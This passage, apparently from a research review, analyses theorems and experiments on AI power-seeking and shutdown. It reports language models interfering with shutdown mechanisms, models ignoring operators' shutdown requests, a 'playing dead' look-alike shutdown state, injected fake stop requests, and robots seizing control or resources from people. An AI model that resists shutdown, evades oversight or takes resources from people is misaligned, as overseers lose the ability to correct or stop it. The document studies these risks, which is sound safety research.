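Continuing in the original fork meets only the third definition. It offers A, B and any mixture of the two, which includes a relabelled copy of shutdown but not shutdown itself. Tarsney's theorem therefore guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to continue as to shut down. When goals have no ties, the probability of continuing is 2/3. Adding lotteries to an option doesn't always make it more likely to be chosen, however. In Tarsney's counterexample, one option gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and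 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries that keep the third probability at 1/6. One swaps the first two probabilities, and the other changes them to 1/6 and 2/3. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the first option, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the second, so the two options are equally likely to be chosen. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have taken the second option anyway.

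Adding only an off switch at the original fork's waypoint produces a stronger ranking, because the agent can then postpone shutdown without giving it up. If it continues, it can still choose shutdown, A or B. An agent whose favourite outcome is shutdown is indifferent between switching off now and later. Otherwise, it strictly prefers to continue. If there are no ties between outcomes and the agent tosses a coin when indifferent, it continues with probability 5/6.

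Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends at no cost, it is useful only in the trivial way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary but argues that they also help predict which risks an agent will take. In the fork with the off switch, an agent that values A at 10, shutdown at 5 and B at 0 would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of ending in B for the chance to continue, while an agent that values shutdown most would accept no risk.

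Tarsney also argues that the results cover more familiar goals. If a surviving agent could, by doing nothing, bring about whatever would have followed its destruction, survival offers at least as many lotteries as death. Free information can't remove a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. He finds the case for resources less secure, because it requires money or energy to help with every possible end.

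### Options that power leaves unranked

Tarsney proves that no ranking that compares every pair of options can be weakly convergent while its strict comparisons are strictly convergent. The proof uses the pair described earlier, in which the agent can either rule out one of three outcomes or raise the probability of one to 3/5.

Ruling out the worst outcome is better than boosting the favourite exactly when the agent's middle value is more than a third of the way from its lowest value to its highest. With the values 10, 5 and 0, ruling out is worth 7.5 and boosting is worth 7. With 10, 2 and 0, ruling out is worth 6 and boosting is worth 6.4. Rearranging the values among the outcomes doesn't change these totals, so a count over permutations is unanimous within each orbit. All six goals in the orbit of 10, 5 and 0 favour ruling out, and all six in the orbit of 10, 2 and 0 favour boosting.

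A numerical measure of power can't solve this problem. Tarsney considers one that averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give to that set. Ruling out scores about 0.69 on this measure and boosting scores 0.65, yet an agent that values the outcomes at 10, 2 and 0 still prefers boosting.

### When near-absolute power is on offer

Tarsney thinks predictions improve when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be worth more to any agent than absolute power. Because expected values change smoothly with probabilities, nearly absolute power is worth nearly as much.

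The unranked pair shows how this works. Suppose the second option lets the agent give its favourite outcome a probability of q instead of 3/5 and splits the rest equally between the other two. If the values are independent uniform draws, the share of goals that favour this option is 2 − 1/q, for any q of at least 1/2:

| Probability the agent can give its favourite (q) | Share of goals that prefer this to ruling out an outcome |
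| --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 89% |
| 1 | 100% |

The two options still can't be ranked by power at any q below 1, because an observer might think that nearly all agents have a middle value close to their highest. But the choice makes little difference to those agents. At q = 0.9, an agent with the values 10, 9.5 and 0 prefers to rule out its worst outcome, but taking the other option would lower its expected value by less than 3 per cent.

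This argument depends only on how valuable the options are once the agent has them, so the difficulty or risk of getting them can still reverse the choice. Tarsney expects his results to have few implications for agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals have nothing close to absolute power and pursuing it is risky. An agent already content with its prospects would also have little reason to take that risk.

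In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that both papers leave open how strong instrumental convergence is. They suggest that assuming more about the environment could strengthen the results. If people keep destroying AI systems, replacing them and frustrating their goals, a desire for power is more likely to end in catastrophe.

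Tarsney's framework supports part of this. In the version of the fork with a random draw, taking control raised the agent's expected value from 5 to 6.25, so the agent would accept up to a 20 per cent risk of its worst outcome, worth 0, to take control. If the draw were more unfavourable, with an expected value of only 1, the agent would accept a risk of up to 84 per cent. But whether an environment is hostile depends on the agent's goal. Under Gallow's assumptions, random agents value every outcome equally on average, so no environment is hostile to them on average. The suggestion by Cappelen and colleagues therefore requires knowing something about what AI systems want, as well as how people treat them.

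### Whether goals depend on the route

The two models and the permutation theorems agree on several changes but for different reasons:

| | Permutation theorems | Gallow | Tarsney |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What stays fixed | One environment | One decision, or one tree of decisions | Two options and the lotteries they offer |
| What varies | Which state gets which reward | The value of each world, drawn independently | The goal, under any distribution that treats outcomes alike |
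| Adding a later choice to one branch | Never makes that branch worse for an agent that maximises average reward | Makes that first move more likely | Never makes that branch less likely |
| Making later choices more reliable | Can restore an exact copy, and with it the guarantee | Raises the probability slightly in the fork | Appeals to more goals as power becomes absolute |

Multiplying every value by ten changes nothing in any of the three, because the agent's options keep the same order. Increasing the values matters only if it changes what the agent can control or might lose.

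The models differ on whether every agent could welcome more power. Tarsney's strongest results require one option to include the lotteries of another. This is impossible in Gallow's grand worlds, where every outcome records the choice that led to it. In the fork with the off switch, "shut down now" and "shut down later" are therefore different outcomes with independent values. Continuing is best with probability 3/4, and shutting down now is strictly best for the remaining quarter of agents. None of them would strictly prefer it in Tarsney's version.

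Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power is arguably impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough. Gallow defends the finer distinctions with the example of an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi and could pause to take humanity's resources. He argues that we shouldn't assume the agent is indifferent to the interruption. An agent that cares only about its final number of digits may well accept the pause, but one that cares about calculating without a break has a reason to refuse, however much power it would gain.

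## Moving an agent from training to a new situation

Gallow and Tarsney draw an agent's goal at random and then offer the agent a choice. A trained agent, however, already has a goal from training when it faces a new choice, so its past behaviour is some evidence about what it will do next. Researchers have proved that an agent that did everything right in training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This seems to conflict with another proved result, that an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will go on accepting it in a similar one.

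### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) proved the pessimistic result in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They call a goal training-compatible if the agent's learned action is the best one under that goal in every state it visited during training. These goals include the reward the designers used and usually many others.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour in training fits both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

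Suppose a warehouse robot learned in training to go to loading bay P rather than bay Q. Any goal compatible with that training must rank P at least as high as Q. The company then moves the robot to a building laid out like the fork in the running example, where the shutdown state, the waypoint, A and B are new to it. The training record contains no information about the rewards of these states, so all six goals in the original table are compatible with that record.

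In their theorem, Krakovna and Kramar apply the swap from the earlier proofs only to the new states. They call a state recurrent if some policy is certain to keep returning the agent to it.

1. Suppose some compatible goal makes shutting down best in the new situation. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. That single reward must be at least as large as the total the agent could get by visiting a recurrent state again and again.
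2. If the agent is patient enough, the discounted number of visits to the recurrent state is more than one. Shutdown must then have a higher reward than the recurrent state.
3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward more than once by continuing, so shutting down is no longer best.
4. The agent visited neither state during training, so the swapped goal is also training-compatible.
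5. Each of n recurrent states gives a different partner goal, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

In the fork, the discounted number of visits to A is γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above 1/2. B is also recurrent, so n is 2 and the guarantee is again 2/3.

### How much each assumption contributes

Krakovna and Kramar make several simplifying assumptions. The agent learns a goal chosen at random from those compatible with its training. There are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, and the agent discounts the future only slightly. The agent also can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training.

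In the fork, counting the shutdown reward only once has a larger effect than the swap. At γ = 0.99, the discounted number of visits to A or B is 99, so if the waypoint is worth nothing, the agent shuts down only if shutdown is worth at least 99 times as much as the better of A and B. All six goals that assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to shutdown, A and B therefore favour continuing. If rewards are drawn uniformly, shutting down is best for about one goal in 29,000, compared with about one in three when the shutdown reward repeats at every step.

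When the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, the sign of the rewards matters a great deal. Subtracting 11 from every reward in the fork makes shutting down the better choice under all six goals, because the agent receives a negative reward once if it shuts down but at every step if it continues. When the shutdown reward repeats, as it does in Turner and colleagues' theorems, subtracting 11 from every reward doesn't change which choice is better.

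Step 4 also requires that the agent could not reach the new states during training. Suppose it could have entered the fork but always chose bay P, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, or about 100 in total at γ = 0.99. That choice is consistent with a goal that assigns a reward of 10 to shutdown and 0 to everything else in the fork, since the agent would have got only about 10 in total there. After the swap, A would give 10 at every step, or more than 900 in total, so an agent with the swapped goal would not have chosen P. CoinRun meets the condition because an agent in a training level can't enter a test level.

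The requirement that shutdown be new to the agent also matters. Suppose that the end states' rewards repeat and are independent draws from one distribution, and that a patient agent in training chose this same shutdown state over k other end states. Shutdown then probably has a high reward, and continuing is best in the fork with probability 2/(k + 3). This probability is 2/3 when k = 0, 1/2 when k = 1 and 1/5 when k = 7. So even a little experience with shutdown can remove the majority in favor of continuing, provided the agent's goal treats shutdown in the new building the same as shutdown in the old one.

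Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks that a modern system's goal would probably carry over to new situations. He disputes the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal compatible with it. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake. This person has never faced this exact choice but has learned not to steal, and so walks away. If every compatible goal were equally likely, the chance of walking away would be at most one half, and it would fall with each additional thing the person could do with the snake. Thorstad argues that large models learn features such as "theft" and apply them to new cases.

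With the featurized rewards described earlier, training fixes the feature weights, which determine the rewards of new states that share those features. Swapping two new states can therefore produce a goal that training has already ruled out.

Turner had made a related objection, based on a network trained to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the top-right corner. Almost any goal for unseen mazes is compatible with that training, including one that rewards only the bottom-left square. In new mazes, though, the network tended to head for the top right and look for cheese once there. Krakovna replied that the set of goals compatible with training could predict that an agent will seek power without predicting its behaviour in general. She also said that the result was about standard reinforcement learning and was not meant for language models.

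The reply is logically sound, but the maze is still evidence against the assumption that goals are drawn at random, and the n/(n + 1) figure depends on that assumption. Someone who drops it could still argue that the things agents typically learn to want, such as cheese or parcels, are easier to get while the agent is running. That argument would depend on what those goals are and would not use the n/(n + 1) figure.

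### A distance between environments

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) reached a more reassuring result. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, they asked whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one environment will behave the same way in a slightly different one. They first needed a way to measure how different two environments are.

They use a bisimulation metric, which compares states by what an agent would experience from them onwards. For a state s in one environment and a state s′ in the other, the distance is

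d(s, s′) = the largest value, over all actions, of (1 − c) × (difference in immediate reward) + c × (distance between the next states)

The number c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. If an action can lead to several next states, the last term is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution over next states into the other. The definition is recursive, but exactly one set of distances satisfies it.

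Two end states with rewards of 0.50 and 0.45 are 0.05 apart, because their rewards differ by that amount at every step. If two starting states have equal rewards, and every action leads from one to the first end state and from the other to the second, the starting states are c × 0.05 apart, or 0.045 when c is 0.9. To compare whole environments, Gunter and colleagues measure the distance from each state in either environment to its nearest counterpart in the other, and take the largest of these distances.

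The metric takes the reward function as given. If a robot's goal ignores its arm position and its action log, then two of the earlier changes, splitting shutdown by arm position and adding the log, each produce an environment at distance zero from the original. Yet if goals are newly drawn, either change can mean that a majority of them no longer favors continuing.

### When near-optimal agents keep shutting down

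Gunter and colleagues call an environment safe, for a margin ε and a time N, if every policy whose value is within ε of the best possible reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average, from every starting state. The fork example can't meet this definition, because an agent in A or B can never shut down.

A simpler robot does meet this condition. It can deliver a parcel, which earns 1 and leads to shutdown, or wait, which earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, waiting reduces the value of the delivery. If the robot waits with a fixed probability at each step, that probability must be below about 0.34 to keep the robot within 0.05 of the best value. A robot that stays within this limit shuts down within 1.6 steps on average, so the environment is safe for ε = 0.05 and N = 2.

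Their theorem is that every safe environment has a threshold δ that limits how far a second environment can differ from it. If the second environment is less than δ away, and its non-shutdown states are all more than √δ away from its shutdown states, then every policy within ε/2 of optimal there reaches shutdown within N + 1 steps on average. In the example, a robot within 0.025 of the best value in such an environment would still shut down within three steps on average.

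The guarantee covers only the average time to shutdown, so an agent could resist for a while and still satisfy it. Gunter and colleagues point out that adding a one-in-N chance of shutdown to every step makes any environment safe by their definition, since the average wait is then at most N steps. For a large N this is a tiny change, and nobody would regard it as a solution. The threshold δ may also be too small to cover any change people care about.

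### A look-alike for shutdown

The theorem needs the condition about √δ because of a case that Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". They add a state that is almost identical to shutdown but that the agent can leave, and they redirect every route into shutdown to this new state.

In the delivery example, suppose one action in the look-alike state earns 0.0001 per step and has a one-in-10,000 chance per step of returning the robot to the start. Every other action earns nothing and leaves the robot where it is, just as in real shutdown. By Gunter and colleagues' formula, the distance between the look-alike and real shutdown is at most

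0.0001 / (1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.001

An optimal robot delivers its parcel, enters the look-alike, stays there for 10,000 steps on average, and then comes out to deliver another parcel, repeating this cycle forever. If the chance of leaving at each step is one in a million and the reward is equally small, the distance between the environments is at most about 0.00001. The robot then stays in the look-alike for a million steps on average, but it still comes out. Even an arbitrarily small distance between the environments doesn't rule this out. The theorem doesn't apply here because, with δ = 0.001, it requires the shutdown state to be more than about 0.03 from every other state.

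The example is less dramatic than it sounds, because no policy can reach real shutdown after the change and the chance to escape adds little value. At γ = 0.9, that chance raises the value of being in the look-alike by only about 0.002, so a robot that stays dormant forever is still within 0.025 of optimal. If real shutdown were still available alongside the look-alike, a perfect optimiser would choose the look-alike for that extra 0.002, while a near-optimal agent might choose either. The small change removes the guarantee, so an agent's behaviour then depends on how it treats very small gains.

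### Language models as fixed policies

It is unrealistic to describe a language model as near-optimal, so Gunter and colleagues prove a separate theorem that doesn't use rewards. A state is the model's internal representation of its input, together with facts about the world that the model can't see. An action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model itself, which stays fixed. The theorem requires only that the model's output probabilities not change too quickly as the representation changes.

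Here safety is the probability that the model eventually shuts down. Under a small enough change to the environment, this probability falls by at most the size of the change multiplied by

(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of shutdown states)

where λ measures how slowly the process leaves the states from which shutdown is still possible. With one shutdown state and λ = 0.9, the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.001 could lower the probability of shutdown by at most 0.11, if 0.001 is small enough for the bound to hold. With λ = 0.99 the multiplier is 10,100, and the same change could lower it by anything up to 1. The bound is therefore of little use for long tasks in which shutdown comes late.

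Playing dead does not contradict this theorem, because the theorem uses a different distance. If a transition leads to shutdown with probability 1, redirecting it to a look-alike state counts as a change of size 2, however similar the two states are.

The size of a change also grows with the number of states, and a language model has an enormous number of them. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for practical use. They add that a more capable model will be better at telling a test from real use, so its representations of the two will be further apart and the bound will be even weaker.

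### How both results can be true

Krakovna and Kramar fix what the agent did in training and let its rewards in the new situation vary freely. Gunter and colleagues' theorem for near-optimal agents requires the rewards in the new environment to be close to those in the old one.

A patient agent that valued shutdown at 1 and its best alternative at 0.5 will still shut down in a new building if the move changes each reward by at most 0.1, because shutdown is then worth at least 0.9 and the alternative at most 0.6. But if training does not determine the rewards in the new building, one goal compatible with training assigns 0 to the new shutdown state and 1 to the alternative. Under that goal, the rewards of the old and new shutdown states differ by 1, so the stability theorem does not apply to the move.

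Whether an agent still accepts shutdown in a new situation therefore depends on whether its goal assigns shutdown about the same value there as in training. Neither theorem can settle whether it does, and Thorstad disputes this point in Krakovna and Kramar's paper. Experiments can at least show how trained systems behave when their surroundings change.

### Grid worlds

In a small grid, researchers can vary the options, rewards and time available and still work out what an optimal agent would do. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) trained small neural networks to cross a grid with two shutdown tiles, under several schemes for rewarding shutdown. At each step, the network chose a direction and whether to accept shutdown if the signal came. The paper then tested the networks with neither, either or both of the tiles disabled.

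If shutdown earns a large reward, optimal policies seek it, which is an obvious fault. An optimal agent that passes over the designated tile without receiving a signal would step back onto it until a signal comes. The trained agents instead walked on to the goal. A theorem about optimal policies would have predicted the wrong behaviour here, and the trained agents behaved better than optimal ones would have.

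Other researchers have tried to remove the preference for a longer life altogether. They train agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent then earns the most by pursuing its goal well at each length and choosing between lengths at random. Thornley reported in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* that simple agents in grid worlds could learn this. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to larger networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, and tested these agents on tasks that were not in their training.

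In the grids, an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a game of the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths. With two lengths, a neutrality score of 1 means an even split, and 0.75 means a split of about 79 to 21.

The summary *Towards shutdownable agents* gives results for two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on held-out tasks. Agents trained with either algorithm scored 0.74 on usefulness, and they scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality. Their usefulness was 11 and 18 per cent higher than that of agents with a more conventional reward. Two fine-tuned language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 1.00 on both measures.

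The permutation theorems do not apply to an agent like this, because it does not meet their central condition. In the fork, shutting down gives a short trajectory and continuing gives a long one. A perfectly neutral agent shuts down half the time whatever its goal, so no permutation of its rewards makes continuing more likely than shutdown. Adding end states behind the waypoint would not change how often this agent shuts down, as long as all trajectories through the waypoint had the same length.

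Thorstad points out that the usefulness score ignores the coins a neutral agent forgoes by letting the game end early, because it compares an agent only with others that chose the same game length. A neutral agent takes the shorter game half the time, even if that game offers a single coin and the longer one offers a thousand. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

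Cullen and colleagues also tested the language models in a kind of situation that their training had not included, in which a model could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. Qwen's average probability of paying was 0.62 without the training and 0.30 with it, while Llama's was 0.42 and 0.23. Without the training, paying was the most likely choice on 59 per cent of prompts for Qwen and 53 per cent for Llama. With it, those shares fell to 1 per cent and zero.

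Krakovna and Kramar's theorem describes this kind of move, although Krakovna didn't intend it for language models. If training left behaviour in new situations undetermined, practice at choosing between lengths should have made no difference to whether a model would give something up to avoid shutdown. The practice made a large difference, which supports Thorstad's view that trained systems generalise from what they have learned. The transfer was still incomplete, because the models did worse here than on the held-out tasks, which resembled the training tasks and on which they had scored almost perfectly.

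### Language models given different instructions

Most shutdown experiments with language models vary what the model is told. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave models a series of problems and warned them partway through that carrying on would lead to shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems. Even when models were explicitly instructed not to interfere, the highest rate of interference was 97 per cent.

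In Thorstad's account of the experiment, how often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. The three most capable of the thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when they had no instruction about it. When they were asked to comply, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

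The theorems don't predict this pattern. The problems and the consequences of carrying on stayed the same between conditions, and only the instructions changed. If a model's goal is to do what it has been asked, new instructions change its goal, and we can't learn how from a count over all possible goals.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, argued that the models were resolving conflicting instructions and did not value survival for its own sake. In their tests, clearer instructions completely removed the resistance to shutdown. According to Thorstad, the result was the same when they told each model that it would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

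That last condition bears on the theory more directly. In the standby version of the fork, a patient agent loses far more from permanent shutdown than from a pause, so a model with its own goals beyond the task should have resisted harder when it learned that the shutdown was permanent. The models did not resist at all, which is evidence against such goals, at least in these models and this set-up. Rajamanoharan and Nanda thought it "perfectly plausible" that resistance would return if someone modified the environment.

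### The same models in many settings

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, varied the surroundings much more widely. They inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of an agent at work and noted how a model responded. The model could check whether the request came from its operator. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

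SWE-bench Verified consists of software bugs to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 of command-line tasks, and SWE-chat of real developers' sessions. The table gives the percentage of tests in which models failed to comply.

| Source of the task | All seven models | Qwen 3.8 27B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 3.6 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
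| SWE-chat | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The other four models each failed to comply at most 1.1 per cent of the time on the first two sources and complied every time on SWE-chat. For some models, a low failure rate in one setting was a poor predictor of the rate in the next. Qwen failed to comply about 13 times as often on command-line tasks as on bug fixes. DeepSeek did worse than Qwen on bug fixes and better on the other two sources.

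These results don't contradict the stability theorem for language models, which covers only small changes. Moving from one kind of task to another is probably a large change. To test the theorem, an experimenter would need to measure how far the model's internal representations moved between two settings, then compare the theorem's bound with the change in compliance.

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests in which the models could not check who had sent the request. On Terminal-Bench 2, non-compliance rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen and from 0 to 23 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5, though it fell slightly for DeepSeek. Stopping and carrying on had the same immediate effects as before, but the tests changed how confident a model could be that its operator wanted it to stop, which the fork leaves out.

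When the researchers hid a fake request to stop in the data that a model was reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never did. A readiness to stop can therefore be a weakness as well as a safeguard. Some of Qwen's apparent resistance on command-line tasks was suspicion. Doubt about the request was the most common reason models gave for resisting on those tasks, and most of those cases came from Qwen. On SWE-chat, however, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the request and found it genuine, so doubt doesn't explain them.

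The timing of the request is the factor closest to what the theorems address. In the fork, if the agent discounts the future, a shorter route to A or B makes continuing best for more goals, so we might expect resistance to rise as a task nears completion. On SWE-bench Verified, resistance rose from 0.3 per cent in the earliest part of the session to 1.2 per cent in the last, and more models wrote near the end that they had almost finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, it peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end, largely because Qwen treated the requests as less suspicious. Position in a recording is only a rough measure of the work remaining, so neither pattern is a strong test of the formula.

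## Adding other agents and contested resources

Every theorem so far involves a single decision-maker, but most people who worry about power-seeking machines fear that the machines will take power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for patient agents tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

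An MDP can contain other agents if their behaviour is fixed. A guard who walks the same round every night affects a robot the same way as a door on a timer, and the permutation theorems still apply if the required copies exist. They stop applying when the guard responds to the robot's goal. The pairing argument swaps two rewards and keeps the rest of the environment fixed, but a guard who knows the robot's goal may act differently after the swap.

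### Having options and having power over people

Thorstad calls the step from the theorems to the conjecture "premise shifting". The argument that AI threatens humanity depends on the claim that many agents would pursue something far enough to disempower people permanently. The theorems most directly support a different claim, that agents resist shutdown. Resistance to shutdown helps explain why people couldn't easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. POWER-seeking doesn't explain this either, because an agent might seek POWER to benefit humanity or save the whales.

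Suppose we add a second agent to the fork example, an operator at the waypoint who decides whether the robot goes on to A or B. The robot knows which one the operator will pick. It can shut down, continue and accept the operator's choice, or take control of the waypoint and choose for itself. The robot maximises average reward, its rewards for the three end states are IID, and taking control carries no penalty.

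| Operator's preference between A and B | Continuing is best if the operator decides | Continuing is best if the robot can take control | Taking control is strictly best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the robot's | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Unrelated to the robot's | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Opposite to the robot's | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

When the robot can take control, continuing is best for the usual two thirds of goals, whatever the operator wants. But the share of goals that give the robot a reason to take power from the operator ranges from zero to two thirds, depending on what the operator wants. The original count therefore gives only an upper limit on that share. If the operator wants what the robot wants, the robot's only remaining incentive is to keep its own options open.

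Thorstad considers this defence of the conjecture: to preserve its options, an agent must take as many resources as it can, partly so that people can't use them to close off those options. He replies with two points from Gallow. Disempowering people might itself close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Also, a bias towards preserving options is not a bias towards maximising the chance that they remain.

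We can quantify Gallow's first point. Suppose that the robot can reach k more end states only with the operator's help, and that the operator's preference between A and B is unrelated to the robot's. Removing the operator makes available the one end state the operator would have refused and eliminates k others. Removal is strictly best for 1/(3 + k) of goals, and keeping the operator is strictly best for k/(3 + k). Each share is a quarter when k = 1, but when k = 9, keeping the operator is better for three quarters of goals and removal for one in twelve.

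The same counting that favours avoiding shutdown can therefore favour keeping people around, if they make more outcomes possible than they prevent, but it does not rule out coercing them. A robot that could force the operator to go on helping could reach every end state. If force carried no penalty, using it would still be strictly better for one goal in twelve and worse for none.

### A theorem about taking resources

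Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, had already modelled the taking of resources directly. Their world consists of separate regions. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions require particular resources, and some produce new ones. The agent's score is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, so resources matter only for what they let it do.

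An agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally. Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which such an agent will act there anyway:

1. The agent has a way of acting in the region that gives back all the resources it uses and also yields new ones.
2. Acting there doesn't tie up anything the agent needs elsewhere at the time.
3. The new resources are enough to carry out a plan in the other regions that is better than the best plan available without them.

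Every optimal strategy then gains new resources from at least one action in the region. The region contributes the same value whatever happens to it, so the strategy with the better plan elsewhere has the higher total value. Theorem 3 extends this result to an agent that cares a little about the region, provided the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth less to the agent than the improvement elsewhere.

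Suppose a robot can deliver ten parcels with its own charge, and spare charge is stored in a yard where people work. A trip to the yard uses two units of charge and brings back five, for a net gain of three, and each extra unit lets the robot deliver one more parcel. The robot can trade with the workers or take their charge, but not both.

| Conditions | What the robot does |
| --- | --- |
| It is indifferent to the yard | Takes the charge and delivers 13 parcels |
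| Leaving the yard alone is worth 2 parcels to it | Takes the charge |
| Leaving the yard alone is worth 4 parcels to it | Leaves it alone |
| The trip uses up 6 units and brings back 5 | Leaves it alone |
| The workers offer a trade with a net gain of 4 units | Trades |
| They make the same offer, but a better tool raises the net gain from taking to 6 | Takes the charge |

The theorem covers trade as well as theft, because buying charge from the workers also yields new resources. The robot chooses theft because it gains more that way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade as long as it gains more by trade than by force, but they think it is reasonable to expect this only if the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

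They also respond to the suggestion that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave people alone. An agent that can gain resources from both the asteroid belt and Earth will use both. It would leave Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, which they find implausible. Sunlight delivers on the order of 10 million joules per day to each square metre of land, and the biomass on it holds roughly another 100 million. This reply depends on the model's assumption that the agent acts in every region at every step. An agent that could work in only one place at a time might leave Earth until it had used up richer places.

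An agent that cares about a region may still interfere with it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares' toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. If it is indifferent to a region and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns all or all but one of the region's bits. If it cares about the region, it still leaves at most one 0 there. Suppose the people in a region want its bits to read 0110. If there are no other regions, the agent burns one 0 and uses the energy to flip the other, which leaves three 1s and a destroyed bit. People in this world are safe only if the agent values the arrangement they want, or at least values leaving them alone.

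In the 2024 paper, Thorstad objects that results of this kind concern normative trade-offs more than instrumental convergence. An agent that gives human interests almost no weight will sacrifice them for something it values more, which we knew without a theorem. The objection is fair but limited. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves expect the theorems to seem trivial to readers who already found the informal argument obvious, and the model doesn't show how many agents would be indifferent to people.

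We can't learn this from the orbits in the permutation theorems either. In a world of two regions with two states each, if a goal assigns a different value to each of the four combinations, then neither the goal nor any reshuffled version of it is indifferent to either region. A goal can be indifferent to a region only if it assigns the same value to many states of the world, as in the earlier example where the position of a robot's arm didn't affect the value.

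However, the theorem fixes one agent's goal and lets the environment vary. An agent that is indifferent to a region will extract resources from it in every environment that meets the three conditions. This is closer to a lasting drive in a single system than results that count how many goals lead to power-seeking. But the same agent would leave people's resources alone if taking them became hard enough or people offered a good enough trade.

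Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model handles other agents only to the extent that the agent can predict the results of its actions in the regions where those others live. The model represents resistance from the workers in the yard as extra resources the robot must use on the trip. The workers have no goals of their own in the model and cannot plan against the robot.

### POWER in games

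Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project Turner supervised, defines a player's POWER with every other player's strategy held fixed. It is the highest expected reward the player's actions could earn for each goal it might have, averaged over those goals. POWER is highest when the player's teammates do whatever it wants and lowest when they sabotage it.

Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, the players' POWER adds up to at least that number. The two sums are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Total POWER can't be lower than the constant because each player's best reply earns at least as much as the strategy it actually plays, and the rewards the players actually earn add up to the constant.

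Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. The first gets 1 if the sides match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. If both always show heads, the first is already winning and the second could win by switching to tails, so each has POWER 1 and the total is 2. If both toss their coins, neither can do better than 1/2, so the total is 1. A player loses POWER when opponents stop making mistakes that the player could exploit. Stavrianos takes this as support for the idea that agents compete for power more as they become more capable.

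The theorem behind that conclusion assumes that the players' interests are completely opposed. It describes how much POWER there is to share in that case, and does not show that agents with merely different goals end up with completely opposed interests. A player's POWER also depends only on the other players' strategies, not its own, so the total can shrink as everyone's strategies improve even if nobody tried to take power from anyone.

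At the other extreme, all players have the same rewards, but they can still lack POWER because they coordinate badly. Suppose two robots each get 2 if they meet at bay P, 1 if they meet at bay Q and 0 if they miss each other. If each plans to go to Q, neither can do better by changing its plan alone, so each has POWER 1 instead of 2. This example counts against Stavrianos's suspicion that the players' total POWER would equal the sum of their best-case POWER.

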